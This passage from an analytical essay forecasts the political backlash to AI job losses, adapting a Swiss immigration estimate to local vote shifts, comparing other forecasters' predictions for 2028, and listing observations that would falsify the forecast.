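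Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects the most important political movement to be in the suburbs. In Fortune's *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, he describes a "Wired Belt" of office workers around big cities, including Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit. He thinks these workers will be more forceful than laid-off factory workers because they write well and know how to reach their congressman. His team estimates that AI threatens 9.3 million American jobs, one-sixth of them in swing states.

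The seven swing states of 2024 have about one-sixth of the threatened jobs and about 18% of the country's population, so the threatened jobs are not concentrated there. Chakravorti's argument works better as a point about close elections, since Trump won Wisconsin by about 29,000 votes. Around Philadelphia, worry about jobs also overlaps with opposition to data centers, as Garekar saw signs against them in the suburbs. A campaign in a county like that could win over voters worried about their jobs or their electricity bills.

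Clerks in college towns and state capitals often work for a university or a state government, so they can pressure elected officials. They may get protection without much public protest, so a forecaster who looked only for rallies would miss it.

### A number from the Swiss border

Research on immigration can supply a number for how far votes might move in a place, and working it out shows how little to trust it. When Switzerland opened its border, support for anti-immigrant parties rose by 6.06 points more in nearby municipalities, and the number of immigrant workers per 100 Swiss citizens rose by 6.14 more, according to the data of Alrababah and colleagues. The ratio is

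$$\frac{6.06}{6.14} \approx 0.99$$

votes per 100 for each extra worker per 100 citizens. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in a town. Treating that as 5 extra workers per 100 citizens gives a vote shift of 4.9 points.

That calculation mixes up two units. The Swiss figure compares workers with all citizens, including children and pensioners, and only about half of a population has a job. In a town of 100 residents with 50 workers, software that does 5% of all the work does as much as

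$$50 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 2.6$$

extra workers. The shift is then 2.6 points. Other versions of the Swiss estimate, with different comparison groups and weights, give ratios as low as 0.45, or 1.2 points for the town.

The Swiss result is also unusually large. Cools and colleagues found that, after correcting for publication bias, the average effect of local immigration across European studies is close to zero. Their estimates for individual places spread around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The Swiss ratio has a standard error of about 0.33, if one ignores the uncertainty in the number of workers. Weighting each figure by its precision gives

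$$\frac{0.99/0.33^2 + 0/0.5^2}{1/0.33^2 + 1/0.5^2} \approx 0.7$$

This is a fairer estimate for the Swiss border itself, and it would mean 1.8 points in the town. But it applies only if the town resembles the Swiss border, with a strong party already campaigning on the issue. For a town chosen without knowing that, the average is the better guide:

| Assumption | Votes per extra worker per 100 residents | Vote shift in the town |
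|---|---|---|
| Swiss estimate as published | 0.99 | +2.6 points |
| Lowest Swiss version | 0.45 | +1.2 |
| Swiss estimate pulled toward the average | 0.7 | +1.8 |
| Average place | about 0 | about 0 |
| Middle half of places | −0.3 to 0.35 | −0.8 to +0.9 |
| 95% of places | −1.1 to 1 | −2.9 to +2.6 |

Applying the immigration research to AI gives a range of about −3 to +3 points, so the direction of the shift is uncertain. The shift is more likely than not under 1 point in either direction.

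The range is probably also too narrow, because it reflects only how reactions to migrants vary across places in Europe. Applying it to software adds uncertainty that nobody has measured. It also isn't clear whose vote would rise by 2 points, since there is no established anti-AI party.

The Swiss effect is also a difference between municipalities near the border and those farther away. If AI does 5% of the work in one town and 4% in the towns around it, the gap equals only about 0.5 workers per 100 residents, and even the full Swiss ratio would give a swing of half a point. This calculation leaves out any national swing. Applying the Swiss estimate to AI is most useful as a warning against inferring large local swings from a map of AI exposure.

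### Anger at AI and anger at foreigners

People who lose out from AI may oppose AI itself, or they may turn against migrants and trade. Groups that can bargain over AI or block it are likely to oppose it directly. A dockworkers' union can bargain over automated cranes, and a town can refuse a building permit for a data center, so they have little reason to look for another target.

Software workers are the group most likely to turn against both AI and immigration. They know the H-1B visa, and the government has shown it is willing to restrict it. A programmer who can't find work may think a lower visa limit is easier to win than a limit on AI coding tools. Clerks could turn against foreign call centers, since Americans in one experiment wanted politicians to stop offshoring more than they wanted them to stop automation. Young graduates are less likely to turn against migrants, because people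 with degrees tend to be friendlier to immigration. They may direct their anger at AI companies and the rich instead.

The second route may be more common in Europe. Radical-right parties there mostly welcome AI but campaign against immigration, so insecure workers can vote for them without opposing AI. Polls about AI wouldn't detect this reaction, but a panel survey could if it showed that people in jobs where firms adopted AI turned against immigration more than similar people in other jobs.

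### What other forecasters expect

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), Andy Hall argued that the real backlash hadn't begun. He counts dislike of AI as backlash only once it becomes concrete demands for punitive policies. In an April Fox News poll that let respondents give any answer, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. Hall also collected three years of AI bills from state legislatures and found that those on work were modest, mostly limiting worker surveillance and automated hiring and firing.

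Hall predicts a populist backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. Past elections suggest that the president's party loses about 1 point of the vote for each point that unemployment rises, and Hall notes that Trump would have lost the 2024 election with 2 points less of the vote. Losing 1 point might have been enough, because a vote that moves to the other side changes the margin by two, and Trump won Pennsylvania, the decisive state, by 1.7 points. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come from ordinary recessions, whereas he expects AI to destroy jobs in a growing economy.

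Economists don't expect the trigger by 2028. In a survey that Hall cites, they forecast 6% unemployment in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. That would be a rise of 1 to 2 points from a starting rate between 4% and 5%, and it would come two years too late. But their forecasts for that scenario varied widely.

Hall thinks people who aren't displaced would react too. Economists have found that voters judge the national economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. A Republican plumber whose daughter can't find a first job may change his vote even though his own work is secure. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based only on lists of exposed jobs, including the table of groups above.

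Saunders agrees with Hall about jobs but thinks a cultural and political backlash had already arrived by May. They disagree mostly over what counts as a backlash. The writer Matthew Yglesias has argued that data centers meet the same resistance as any large project. If he is right, the 41 contests are weak evidence of opposition to AI. However, some voters in focus groups had complaints specific to technology, such as a fear that data centers would expand surveillance. Researchers could test Yglesias's claim by comparing these votes with votes on equally large warehouses or power lines in similar counties.

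Writing soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Leicht predicted that Democrats would campaign against AI over jobs and that Republicans would defend its build-out. Democrats already campaign against big corporations, and their voters are more exposed to AI. A governing party can't easily run against something it has promoted, and Republicans would also lose donors in the technology industry if they turned on AI. He thought Republicans could argue that the country would lose some office work but gain blue-collar jobs building data centers.

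Events have supported the Democratic half of this forecast better than the Republican half. By September 2026 Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans, though Winsor (2026) wrote that month in *Smart Republicans Are Terrified* that neither party had claimed the issue and that Democrats had done little except on data centers. After the midterms a Democratic group began work on an AI agenda for 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The Republican half is weakest in the counties that were expected to gain from the build-out, since voters there rejected data centers too.

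文化纵横's *最先拥抱AI的民主党，为何被AI反噬* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reaches the opposite conclusion about who benefits, forecasting that AI will help bring in a new political era led by conservatives. It argues that Republicans are combining light regulation with an active jobs policy to win voters of different classes, while Democrats have drifted away from both technology leaders and workers. Democrats then won Congress in November, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

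In a 2026 article also called *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He expects voters to react to job losses, the use of AI for hacking and biological weapons, and government surveillance. His main reason is how quickly AI is improving. If the capabilities of the best models double every four months, they will double eight times by the election and be about 250 times greater.

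In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) also calls AI the number-one issue of 2028. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so his company gains if people see AI as that important. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reported the November results as a rebuke to the technology industry. But advances in AI don't translate directly into votes. AI improved enormously between Hall's essay in May and the November election, yet only about 1% of people in two quite different polls still named it as their top issue. The other dangers McGuire describes could change that overnight, because a single serious cyberattack would reach every voter without waiting for employers to adopt AI or change their hiring.

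These forecasts are partly compatible because Hall predicts when job losses would produce a mass movement, Leicht predicts which party would lead it, and McGuire predicts how high AI would rank among voters' concerns. They conflict over whether AI can dominate an election while unemployment is low. The Swiss case suggests that it could after years of campaigning, but two years is a short time for that. A reasonable guess is that AI has a one-in-five chance of being among the top three issues in the 2028 exit polls.

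### What would count against this forecast

By the end of 2028, several observations would show that parts of the forecast were wrong:

- Voters reject more than a third of local restrictions on data centers. Opposition there would then be weaker than the 2026 results suggest.
- The largest strikes and campaigns over AI come from private-sector clerks or unemployed graduates, while unions in ports, newsrooms and hospitals stay quiet. In that case stakes matter more than means, and the ranking of groups is close to backward.
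- Similar places that differ only slightly in their use of AI swing more than 3 points apart, and researchers can trace the gap to lost work. The transfer from immigration would then have understated local effects.
- Workers whose employers adopt AI don't turn against immigration or trade any more than other workers do. That would count against the second route.
- More than 10% of voters name AI as their main issue while unemployment stays low. Hall's trigger would then be unnecessary, and McGuire would be closer to the truth.
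- Unemployment rises by 2 points, most voters blame AI, and AI still decides few votes. That would be the most damaging result for Hall, and it would also mean that losing work matters less to politics than the stakes score assumes.

The dockworkers' forecast will take longer to test, because their contract doesn't expire until 2030.
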